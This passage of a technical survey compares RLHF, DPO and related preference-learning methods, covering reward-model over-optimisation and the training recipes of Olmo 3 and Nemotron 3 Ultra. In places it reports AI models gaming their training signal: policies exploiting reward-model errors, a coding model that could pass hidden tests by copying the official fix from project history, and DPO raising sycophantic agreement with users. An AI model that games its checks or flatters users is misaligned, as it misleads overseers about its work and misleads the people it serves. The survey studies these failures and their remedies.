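At that level of noise, a true preference of 73% appears in the labels as about 52%, which leaves very little to learn. An explicit reward model trained on such labels will make many mistakes. Iterative DPO then takes that model's highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses and treats the preference between them as certain, though it is weak and often mistaken. The policy trains on those mistakes and generates more responses that the reward model overrates, which the same model then scores.

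DP3O uses the same kind of model but keeps its uncertainty, so a probability of 0.52 changes the policy very little. DP3O also trains only on stored responses, so the policy can't generate unfamiliar ones for the explicit model to score. Its advantage over DPO was 10.5 points with 30% of labels flipped but only 2.3 points with 45% flipped. Few real datasets are likely to be that noisy, but the result shows that a separate reward model helps only while its errors are small enough not to accumulate.

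### When a model cannot express the right answer

All these experiments start the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint, but in practice the two often differ in size. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses which method performs better if one of the models is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the right answer. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and measures success by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

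| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the target distribution? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No, with matching limits | RLHF and DPO are equal, and online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, with different limits | Either can win |

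The second row matters most here because it describes a reward that is simpler than the policy it calls for. In the example with A, B and C, suppose C's reward is 6 instead of 2, and the policy is so limited that it must multiply the probabilities of B and C by the same factor. It then can't reach the target. RLHF uses the rewards directly to find the best policy within this limit, which gives B and C a combined probability of 0.95. DPO fits win probabilities, which are nearly the same for a large reward gap and a very large one, so it gives B and C only 0.84 and reaches an objective of 2.26 instead of 2.36. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO cannot always close this kind of gap, even with a sampling method designed to bring it closer to the true objective.

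In the third row, the reward model is the limiting factor. DPO does not use a separate reward model and can recover the target exactly, while RLHF optimises a reward that remains wrong even with unlimited data. A developer with a strong policy and a small reward model may therefore do better without the reward model.

They tested these cases with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, on questions about safety. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better than online DPO with a weak policy and worse with a weak reward model, as the theory predicts. With both weakened, online DPO did better, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak.

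Even when both models can express the right answer, they may need different amounts of data. Shi and colleagues study two-token responses whose reward depends on only k of the first token's d features, plus one simple feature of the complete response. As in the earlier example with X and Y, the policy's choice of first token must also take account of what the reference policy is likely to write next, and this can involve all d features. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants and minor factors, the errors are:

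reward model: at most √(k · log d / n)

DPO: at least d / n

With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, and 10,000 comparisons, the error bounds are about 0.1 for the reward model and 1 for DPO. The reward model's advantage depends on a training method that looks for rewards with few relevant features, which ordinary reward-model training does not explicitly do. The advantage also shrinks with more comparisons, because DPO's bound falls faster, and the two bounds are equal at about 1.1 million comparisons. A slower method of fitting the reward has an error of at most k · log d / n, where k is the number of relevant features, d the total number of features and n the number of comparisons. This method keeps its advantage over DPO for any number of comparisons.

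The researchers also trained a separate reward model and DPO's implicit one on 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, again with GPT-2 Large. The separate model was more accurate, most clearly when data were scarce.

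## What happens when the reward model is wrong

A reward model's better accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a better policy. The held-out test uses a fixed set of responses, while training makes high-scoring responses more likely, some of which score highly only because the reward model overrates them. The more strongly training optimises the score, the more of these overrated responses the policy produces. Over-optimisation begins when they reduce true quality by more than training still improves it elsewhere, so true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

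A scoring error on one rare response can be enough to distort the target distribution. Suppose the toy example also includes a response D, with a true reward of −3, and the reward model scores D at 5 but scores A, B and C correctly. The reference policy writes A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.499, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.001. The table shows how the target distribution for the reward model's scores changes as β falls.

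| β | KL from the reference | Probability of D | Average score | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 1.13 |
| 0.7 | 1.33 | 0.19 | 2.24 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 0.62 | 3.76 | −1.18 |

Only about one in 500 pairs sampled from the reference policy contains D, so a held-out test would barely register the error.

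### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

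They wrote the gain in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) under the first formula and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second formula can't hold close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

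Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality fell more slowly after the peak. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

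Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. D plays that role in the toy example. Random error alone would not produce the fall. If each score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of score would bring half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the score but would not fall.

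They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons, each response suits a given prompt with probability p, and the policy may move at most K in KL divergence from the reference. No policy can then gain more than:

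σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The best of N normal draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. A KL budget of K lets a policy pick roughly the best of e^K responses, which gives the square-root rise at the start of the 2022 curves. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about the others, so a budget far above log M is useless. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

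Excess budget does no harm in this theory if each response's score equals its expected true reward given the labels. A response unlike anything in the data would then get an average score. A neural network isn't guaranteed to score responses this way, and it can give D a 5.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. The best gain over all values of n followed √(log M) closely, explaining 99.2% of the variation for the smallest model. But log M fit almost as well, explaining 99.0%, so the slow growth is much better established than the exact formula. In these tests, they selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy.

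### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With a weak KL penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

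The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fits about equally well, so the data do not favour either formula.

IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC, as expected from its fixed target for the margin. Small models did worse, and the 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy peaks at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller one, but they held the reward model fixed. Under DPO, a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model, so both results are consistent with larger reward models being more robust.

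RLHF moves probability to D because the reward model gives D a high score. Offline training can do so without scoring D, because a loss on margins does not determine how much probability goes to responses outside the data, as the earlier examples with C showed.

Rafailov and colleagues reproduced this with a small recurrent network. They fine-tuned it on one sequence, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. Under all three losses, both sequences became less likely, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

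A developer cannot detect over-optimisation from the training loss. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Evaluating newly generated responses would reveal the problem, but that requires a judge, even if training does not. Correcting for one known bias is not enough to prevent over-optimisation, which still occurred in the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a penalty on length.

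### NVIDIA's test of three kinds of access

Sun and colleagues directly varied access to the judge. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then used them to generate several responses to each of 120,000 chat prompts. Nemotron-4-340B-RM, the ground-truth judge, scored the responses. In each preference pair, the winner was the highest-scoring response and the loser was picked at random from the others.

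The offline runs trained on those judged responses. In one set of online runs, the judge scored the policy's new responses, and in the other, a reward model trained on the stored preference data scored them. The judge also evaluated every final policy. The table gives win rates over the starting model, first on held-out prompts from the same source and then on AlpacaEval prompts. "RPO" means the Bernoulli loss, or its softmax extension when there are four responses.

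| Training | Responses per prompt | 8B, same source | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, same source | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2 | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| Offline SimPO | 2 | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| Offline KTO | 2 | 65.8% | 62.8% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| Offline RPO | 2 | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Offline RPO | 4 | 70.2% | 72.3% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Offline squared error | 2 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
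| Offline squared error | 4 | 60.1% | 63.8% | 76.1% | 73.4% |
| Online RPO, judge | 4 | 78.6% | 77.9% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| RLOO, judge | 4 | 77.9% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 76.1% |
| Online RPO, learned reward model | 4 | 57.3% | 58.5% | 52.9% | 52.2% |
| RLOO, learned reward model | 4 | 57.3% | 56.7% | 52.6% | 53.8% |

The cleanest comparison uses RPO with four responses throughout. On prompts from the same source, switching from stored responses to new ones raised results by 8.4 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B when the judge scored the new responses, but lowered them by 12.9 and 24.2 points when the learned model did. Both online versions could get a score for any response at any time, so the difference between them comes from the quality of the scores.

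The judge had also labelled the offline data, so the 8-point gain comes from having it score the policy's own responses instead of the starting model's. A larger number of judged responses can't explain the gain, because the 70B online runs covered at most 13% of the prompts, or about 64,000 new responses, while the offline dataset held at least 240,000.

The results for the learned reward model, if anything, overstate how well it would work in practice, because Sun and colleagues used the judge's scores on separate prompts to choose the best checkpoint and settings of every run. The learned model's scores kept rising during training while the judge's fell, so a developer without the judge would probably have trained past the best checkpoint. Even with this selection, a policy trained on the learned model's scores was barely better than the one it started from.

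### Why a learned reward model helped elsewhere

In other experiments, training on new responses labelled by a learned model beat offline training on the same original pairs.

| Experiment | Policy and task | Source of the original labels | When the policy wrote new responses | What the learned model supplied | Change from offline training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | 1.4B and 2.8B, summaries | People | Once, before training | Winner | +6.4 and +5.9 points |
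| Tang and colleagues | 770M, four datasets | 11B preference model | At every step | Winner | Higher peak on all four |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.8B, dialogue | 7B reward model | In three rounds | Winner | +9.4 points |
| Sun and colleagues | 8B and 70B, open-ended chat | 340B reward model | At every step | Scores | −12.9 and −24.2 points |

The experiments differ in too many ways for a firm explanation, but some candidates fit better than others.

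Label noise is an unlikely cause, because NVIDIA's judge was consistent. Stopping too late is also unlikely, given how the researchers chose checkpoints. A weak KL penalty could have contributed. In the 70B online RPO runs, even with the strongest penalty they tried, a score difference of 0.1 required a margin of 100. Such a weak penalty can hardly have restrained the policy, so the restraint had to come from early stopping. If a KL penalty works mainly like early stopping, as in the 2022 experiments, a stronger one would not have helped much, but nobody has tested that in this set-up.

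The offline baseline was probably harder to beat because NVIDIA's stored responses came from the starting model. The same condition narrowed online DPO's lead in the summarisation experiments. This could explain why a learned reward model brought no benefit, but not why it did so much worse.

Reward-model quality is the most plausible reason for the rest. Sun and colleagues conclude that training a reward model on the preference data is probably not enough. Their pairs contrasted the best of several responses with a random one, so many comparisons were presumably easy. A reward model trained on such pairs may learn little about ranking good responses against each other, which online training requires. Open-ended chat is also far more varied than Reddit summarization, which may make a good reward model harder to train. Both points are conjecture, and the second has a counterexample, since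 one of the four datasets where Tang's group saw a gain came from Chat Arena.

How the scores are used could also matter. If a reward model only picks a winner, overrating D by 0.1 and by 10 can have the same effect. With RPO or RLOO, a larger error pushes the policy toward a larger shift in probability. This too is a guess, and Xu's group got good results from PPO using a learned model's scores.

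The 70B result is the hardest to explain, because a larger reward model should be more robust. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gain less from a given reward model because they start out better, which may partly explain the result. NVIDIA also trained the two reward models differently, using the Bradley-Terry loss for the 8B model and regression for the 70B model.

A direct test would keep NVIDIA's prompts and policies and change one thing at a time: how the pairs are built, whether the reward model supplies scores or winners, and how often the policy writes new responses. It would also compare the reward model's accuracy on the original pairs with its accuracy on pairs from later policies, to see whether its errors grow as the policy trains.

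### Training against the worst of several reward models

If one reward model might be wrong, a developer can train several and trust a score only as far as they agree. Fisch and colleagues call this a pessimistic objective:

maximise: smallest over i of [ average rᵢ under π − average rᵢ under π_ref ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Each rᵢ is one reward model. Subtracting the reference policy's average removes any constant that one model adds to all its scores.

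In the toy example, suppose a second reward model scores D correctly at −3. Raising D's probability above 0.001 lowers the gain under the second model, and cutting it below 0.001 lowers the gain under the first. The best policy therefore keeps D's probability at 0.001 and changes only how the rest is divided among A, B and C. At β = 0.5, its true average reward is 1.76, compared with −1.18 for a policy trained on the first model alone. If both models overrated D, the method would give no protection.

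With query access, a developer can score each new response with every reward model and use the lowest score. Offline training needs a different form, and Fisch and colleagues extend their distillation loss:

pessimistic distillation loss = smallest over i of [ distillation loss for rᵢ ] + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The first term lets the policy match whichever reward model it can fit best. The second term favours reward models whose target policy stays close to the reference policy. It is a forward KL divergence, averaged over the reference policy's responses, so it penalises a policy that makes those responses much less likely. Even with a single reward model, this penalty hedges against other reward models that would give similar scores on the data.

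To test it, the researchers built sets of 30,000 summary pairs in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained five reward models on subsets with different degrees of length bias, so that the models would disagree about length. The pessimistic versions beat DPO and IPO on the biased sets. However, the researchers had to know which bias to vary when they designed the ensemble, and a developer may not know what is wrong with the data.

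### A penalty stronger than KL

Another remedy changes the penalty and needs only the original pairs. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence grows too slowly when a policy concentrates on responses that were rare in the data. They measure the shift by its coverage coefficient:

C = average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), over responses y sampled from π

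Apart from constants, C is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two policies, and it equals 1 when they agree. In the toy example, reducing β from 1 to 0.5 raises the KL divergence from 0.46 to 3.95 and C from 4.1 to 382.

This coefficient limits how far the reward model can mislead the policy. If ε is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

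error in the policy's average reward ≤ √(C · ε)

The error on D is 8 and the reference produces D once in 1,000 attempts, so ε is 8²/1,000 = 0.064. At β = 0.5 the bound is about 4.9. The actual difference between the average score (3.76) and the true average (−1.18) is also about 4.9. Errors that are rare in the data can do little harm to a policy with a small C.

The resulting method, χPO, replaces log z in DPO with z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It also clips the difference in this term between the preferred and rejected responses to a fixed range. The added z comes from the χ² penalty. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation that lets DPO do without a reward model.

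The optimal policy can then raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the rewards. Under a KL penalty, the factor can reach exp(R/β). With R = 5 and β = 0.5, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. With the same faulty scores and β = 0.5, the policy trained under the combined penalty gives D a probability of 0.007 and has a true average reward of 1.28. With the KL penalty alone, the true average reward cannot exceed about 1.14 at any β, because a larger β limits the improvement on C and a smaller one gives D too much probability.

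Huang and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons and a suitable β, χPO falls short of any policy you compare it with by at most:

constant · √( C · log(number of candidate policies) / n )

Here C is calculated for the comparison policy alone. χPO's guarantee is therefore relative to the best policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and nobody knows how to find the best β from the data alone. The χ² penalty also works with an explicit reward model, so it can be used in both settings.

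In the same paper, Huang and colleagues prove that the offline form of pessimism, DPO with an added KL(π_ref ‖ π) term, lacks their guarantee unless the set of candidate policies is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Language models do not meet this condition. The proof concerns worst cases, so it does not contradict the good results on length-biased summaries.

### Labelling what the policy now writes

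Pessimism and stronger penalties keep a policy away from responses that the reward model may have misjudged, while new labels can correct the misjudgment. At β = 0.5, the toy policy writes D 62% of the time, so 47% of its response pairs contain D and a different response, compared with 0.2% of the reference policy's pairs. One round of labelling the toy policy's pairs with the ground-truth judge would expose the error.

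Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their fitted curve. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal stages and retrains the reward model before each, the gain becomes:

gain = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The extra term, b · d · log k, offsets part of the fall. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add together. It implies that ten rounds could achieve ten times the best gain of one round, so it must fail at some point. The researchers predicted this formula but did not run the rounds to test it.

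NVIDIA's 2025 experiments come close to testing this. The judge provided new labels for each round of offline training and new scores throughout online training. The table shows win rates against the original starting model on prompts from the same source.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, offline DPO | 68.0% | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| 70B, offline RPO | 75.9% | 85.2% | 90.3% |
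| 70B, online RPO | 85.7% | 88.3% | 90.1% |

By the third round, offline training had caught up with online training on these prompts, though it was still slightly behind on AlpacaEval (92.2% against 93.8%). Each round also added new prompts and made the latest policy the reference, which weakens the KL penalty, so the new labels do not account for all of the improvement.

Generating new responses without getting new labels from the judge is riskier, as Zhang et al. found when iterative DPO got worse with each round on very noisy labels.

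## Which losses developers use with each kind of access

Sun and colleagues could relabel every round of responses because their judge was a reward model. Developers who rely on human judges can't relabel at will, which limits the losses they can use. The table lists the main losses for each of the four kinds of access.

| Kind of access | Losses a developer can compute | Work during training | Models in memory | Main way it fails |
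|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth judge or verifier, open to queries | PPO, RLOO, GRPO, online DPO, online RPO | Policy writes responses, judge or verifier scores them | Policy; judge, if it is a model; reference, if there is a KL penalty; value network for PPO | Policy finds loopholes in the checks, or all responses to a prompt get the same score |
| Reward model learned from the same pairs, open to queries | The same | Policy writes responses, reward model scores them | Policy; reward model; reference, if there is a KL penalty; value network for PPO | Over-optimisation of the reward model's errors |
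| Fixed responses with scores | Distillation, RPO, InfoNCA, DRO, QRPO | None | Policy; reference; second network for DRO | Responses without a score gain probability |
| Fixed pairs with hard labels | DPO, IPO, SLiC, SimPO, χPO | None | Policy; reference, except for SimPO | Margins grow without limit, or responses outside the data gain probability |

A developer can always move down the table by discarding information, for example by turning unit-test results into pairs for DPO, but needs a new source of labels to move up. According to Lambert, storing the reference policy's probabilities before training cuts DPO's peak memory use by about half.

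### Why people cannot score every step

In the main reinforcement learning stage described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model wrote 8,192 responses per batch, 16 for each prompt. At one minute per response, a person would need 137 hours to score one batch. A run of 750 steps at that batch size would take over 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Scoring each batch in 1,000 seconds, a typical step time for a large reasoning model, would take nearly 500 people working at once.

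Human preferences collected once can't score the policy's new answers, so developers usually train a reward model on them. NVIDIA now uses generative reward models, which are language models that reason in text about two responses before scoring them. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it started with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and trained it, also with GRPO, on human preference data and synthetic safety examples. The human labels serve as a verifier in this training because they show whether the reward model judged the old answers correctly.

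These reward models take a lot of compute to query. In the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model compares every pair of responses to a prompt, which would mean 120 comparisons for 16 responses. NVIDIA also adjusts the scores for length and gives a bonus to short answers that are good enough, because responses otherwise get longer quickly during training.

A developer without preference data can prompt an existing language model to judge responses. The resulting preferences reflect the judge model and its prompt. The judge can score new responses during reinforcement learning or label pairs for DPO. Lambert says that most modern DPO uses labels from a strong model, and that AI feedback works just as well as human feedback.

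The remaining option is to keep using people but ask them to compare the latest policy's responses only between rounds of offline training.

### NVIDIA's advice from 2025

Based on their experiments, Sun and colleagues suggest several rounds of online training if a developer has a strong reward model or a verifier to train against. If human labelling is plentiful, they suggest rounds of offline training, with a new preference dataset for each. They recommend the Bernoulli form of RPO, or its softmax extension, in both cases.

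Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) with rounds of DPO on newly collected preference data. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 (2025) with GRPO and verifiers, and NVIDIA trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct with RLOO and a reward model. For a developer with only a fixed set of human labels, offline methods can be competitive.

### Olmo 3 uses fixed pairs, then verifiers

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) describes its training in unusual detail in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while its Instruct models answer directly. Both are trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on fixed preference pairs, then a version of GRPO.

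For most of these pairs, the label records only whether the large or the small Qwen 3 model wrote each response, because nobody compared the responses. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Ai2 used about 200,000 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Think model and 260,000 for the Instruct model. The Instruct set also includes multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

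Ai2 then uses reinforcement learning, on about 105,000 prompts for Think and 172,000 for Instruct. Verifiers compare maths answers with the correct ones, run code against test cases, and check explicit instructions such as format rules. For open-ended chat, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model judges each response and gives it a score between 0 and 1, which may be wrong.

Ai2 removed the KL penalty from its version of GRPO and reports that this allows larger changes to the policy without causing over-optimisation or instability.

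To test whether the losing responses matter, the researchers started with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Fine-tuning it further on the winning responses alone lowered the average to 64.5, even though the model that wrote them scored 83.2. Running DPO on the pairs instead raised the average to 72.9. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on the winners hurt because they were worse than the examples the model had already learned from. If so, a response that is no longer worth imitating can still be useful when paired with a worse one.

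Another experiment separated DPO from reinforcement learning, again with the 7-billion-parameter Think model. AIME 2025 is a maths competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
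| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| All three | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO added 2.6 points to the average, reinforcement learning added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0, which is nearly the sum of the separate gains. Each row comes from a single evaluation run, so DPO's 0.8-point lead is weak evidence that it works better than reinforcement learning. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of access, because DPO's pairs contain reasoning written by a larger model, while the verifiers used in reinforcement learning only check the policy's own answers.

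DPO seems to help partly by widening the range of problems the model can solve. When the researchers let each model try each AIME problem up to 32 times, the DPO model was more likely to find a correct answer at least once. Reinforcement learning can then make those successes more frequent.

### What improved at each stage, and what got worse

The division of labour is clearer in the 32-billion-parameter models. IFBench is a harder test of following precise instructions, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for response length. Ai2 first trained Think with 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

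| Model and stage | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, fine-tuning | 66.2 | 75.8 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| Think, after DPO | 70.7 | 81.9 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| Think, 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 83.5 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| Think, 2,300 steps | 78.1 | 83.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Instruct, fine-tuning | 8.2 | 35.4 | 29.7 | 42.2 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 23.3 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 69.7 |
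| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 57.9 | 54.7 | 39.7 | 59.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved the skills that verifiers can check, but both models lost much of their chat improvement from DPO. The longer run returned Think's AlpacaEval score to its pre-DPO level. The 7-billion-parameter Think model did not show this decline, and AlpacaEval uses a different judge from the one in training. Even so, the falling scores give some reason to doubt Ai2's claim that removing the KL penalty caused no over-optimisation.

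A narrower set of tasks could have made the decline worse. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on precise instructions, its AlpacaEval score fell as its instruction score rose. Training on a mixture of tasks kept both scores high. The mixed run earned less training reward in each area than the specialised runs, but its benchmark results were as good or better. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) similarly reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on them in separate stages.

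Training on the fixed pairs also increased sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs from the large and small Qwen models led to more sycophantic agreement than training only on GPT-judged pairs. If a label records which model wrote a response, DPO can teach the policy any habit that distinguishes the two models, including unwanted ones. Later checks on maths, code and formatting do little to discourage such a habit.

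### The price of online training

Reinforcement learning used far more computation than a single pass over stored pairs. Responses from Ai2's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 servers generated responses while 8 trained the policy, and the training servers spent 75% of their time waiting. For the 7-billion-parameter model, generation used about 14 times as much computation as training.

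Much of this training time depended on engineering. Ai2's first reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter Think model took about 15 days, and a repeat with improved software took 6 days. One change let the servers load each new version of the policy while they were still writing a response. This made generation up to four times as fast without hurting accuracy, but a single response could then come from several versions of the policy. Mixing versions does little harm, perhaps because training has been found to tolerate slightly old responses.

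Discarded responses add to the compute required. Ai2 dropped groups in which every response got the same score and kept sampling until it had a full batch. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it also tried each prompt eight times beforehand and removed prompts that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra learns from specialised teachers

NVIDIA's pipeline for Nemotron 3 Ultra starts with supervised fine-tuning, then applies GRPO to many kinds of task at once. The next stage uses more than ten teachers, which are versions of the model specialised in areas such as chat, web search and software engineering. No stage trains the final model directly on fixed preference pairs.

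The chat teacher learns from a generative reward model. NVIDIA's researchers noticed that larger and more capable policies exploited reward models more, especially when the reward model was smaller or weaker. This differs from the 2022 experiments, in which larger policies did not over-optimise noticeably sooner. NVIDIA's observation comes from much more capable models, though it is not a controlled comparison. The researchers responded by building a new reward model from Ultra itself. It can evaluate responses against written principles, so they can change what it rewards between rounds of training without retraining the reward model.

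Developers also have to protect verifiers from being gamed. The software engineering teacher is rewarded when its code passes hidden tests, and it could pass them by copying the official fix from the project's later history. NVIDIA therefore deletes that history from each copy of the project and blocks attempts to download it.

The teachers then pass on their skills through on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes a response, and the relevant teacher reports how likely it would have been to write each token. Training maximises the average, over the student's own responses, of:

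log π_teacher(y|x) − log π_student(y|x)

This average is minus the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher, so the teacher takes the place of the target distribution. In the toy example with A, B and C, suppose the teacher has reached the target and the student starts as the reference policy. The student then receives signals of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 for the three responses. Each signal is the response's true reward (0, 1 or 2) minus log Z, so the expected update is the same as in reinforcement learning with the true rewards.

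A teacher's probabilities already account for Z(x), so training doesn't need a group of responses to estimate a baseline. NVIDIA used one response per prompt at this stage and found no benefit from using more. The teacher also gives a signal for every token, while a verifier usually gives one result for the whole response.

### A teacher must understand what the student writes

Many of the teachers had been fine-tuned on different data than the student, and distillation from them worked poorly at first. NVIDIA added a short warm-up in which the student trained on examples from the teachers' data.

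| Benchmark | Student at the start | Distillation without warm-up | Distillation after warm-up | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, office work | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp, web search | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE, difficult academic questions | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The researchers suggest that, without the warm-up, the student's responses were too unfamiliar for the teachers to score reliably. Coverage therefore still matters with query access, but it depends on whether the scorer can judge the policy's responses rather than on whether the data cover them. However, the comparison doesn't include scores for the student after the warm-up alone, and the warm-up may have taught it some of these skills directly.

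HLE shows another limit of scoring the student's own responses. The teacher had gained knowledge from a large set of additional examples, but the student rarely wrote the kind of reasoning needed to use it. Scoring can make good responses more common, but it is a slow way to teach reasoning that the student almost never produces. Responses written by a stronger model can provide examples of that reasoning.

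### How the advice compares with newer recipes

Ai2 and NVIDIA both follow Sun and colleagues' first recommendation, to train online where a verifier or strong reward model exists, but not their advice to use RPO. Both chose versions of GRPO instead, and NVIDIA then added distillation. Online RPO outperformed RLOO in the 2025 experiments, but it has not become the standard choice, even at NVIDIA.

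The second recommendation fits Llama 3 better than these newer models, whose recipes do not rely on rounds of offline training with fresh human labels. Ai2 gets its pairs from other language models, and NVIDIA uses human preferences to train a reward model for online training. That approach barely improved the policy in the 2025 experiments, but NVIDIA's reward models are larger than the ones used there, reason before scoring, and are trained on separately collected human data. NVIDIA's stage-by-stage results do not show how much these reward models contribute, so its use of them is only weak evidence that they have solved the problem.

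Some developers use both fixed pairs and online training, which the advice treats as alternatives for different situations. Ai2 had verifiers but got better results by running DPO first. The policy learned from contrasts between other models' reasoning in the pairs, and training with the verifiers then corrected the policy's own mistakes. Lambert reports that Liquid AI similarly trained LFM2 (2025) with a length-normalised form of DPO on partly refreshed responses, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiers.

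### What the leading laboratories may be doing

The companies behind the most capable closed models publish much less about their training losses. Lambert offers hypotheses about why DPO seems to come up so rarely at the frontier. He suspects that most large laboratories have enough engineers to build online systems with higher peak performance. He thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one.

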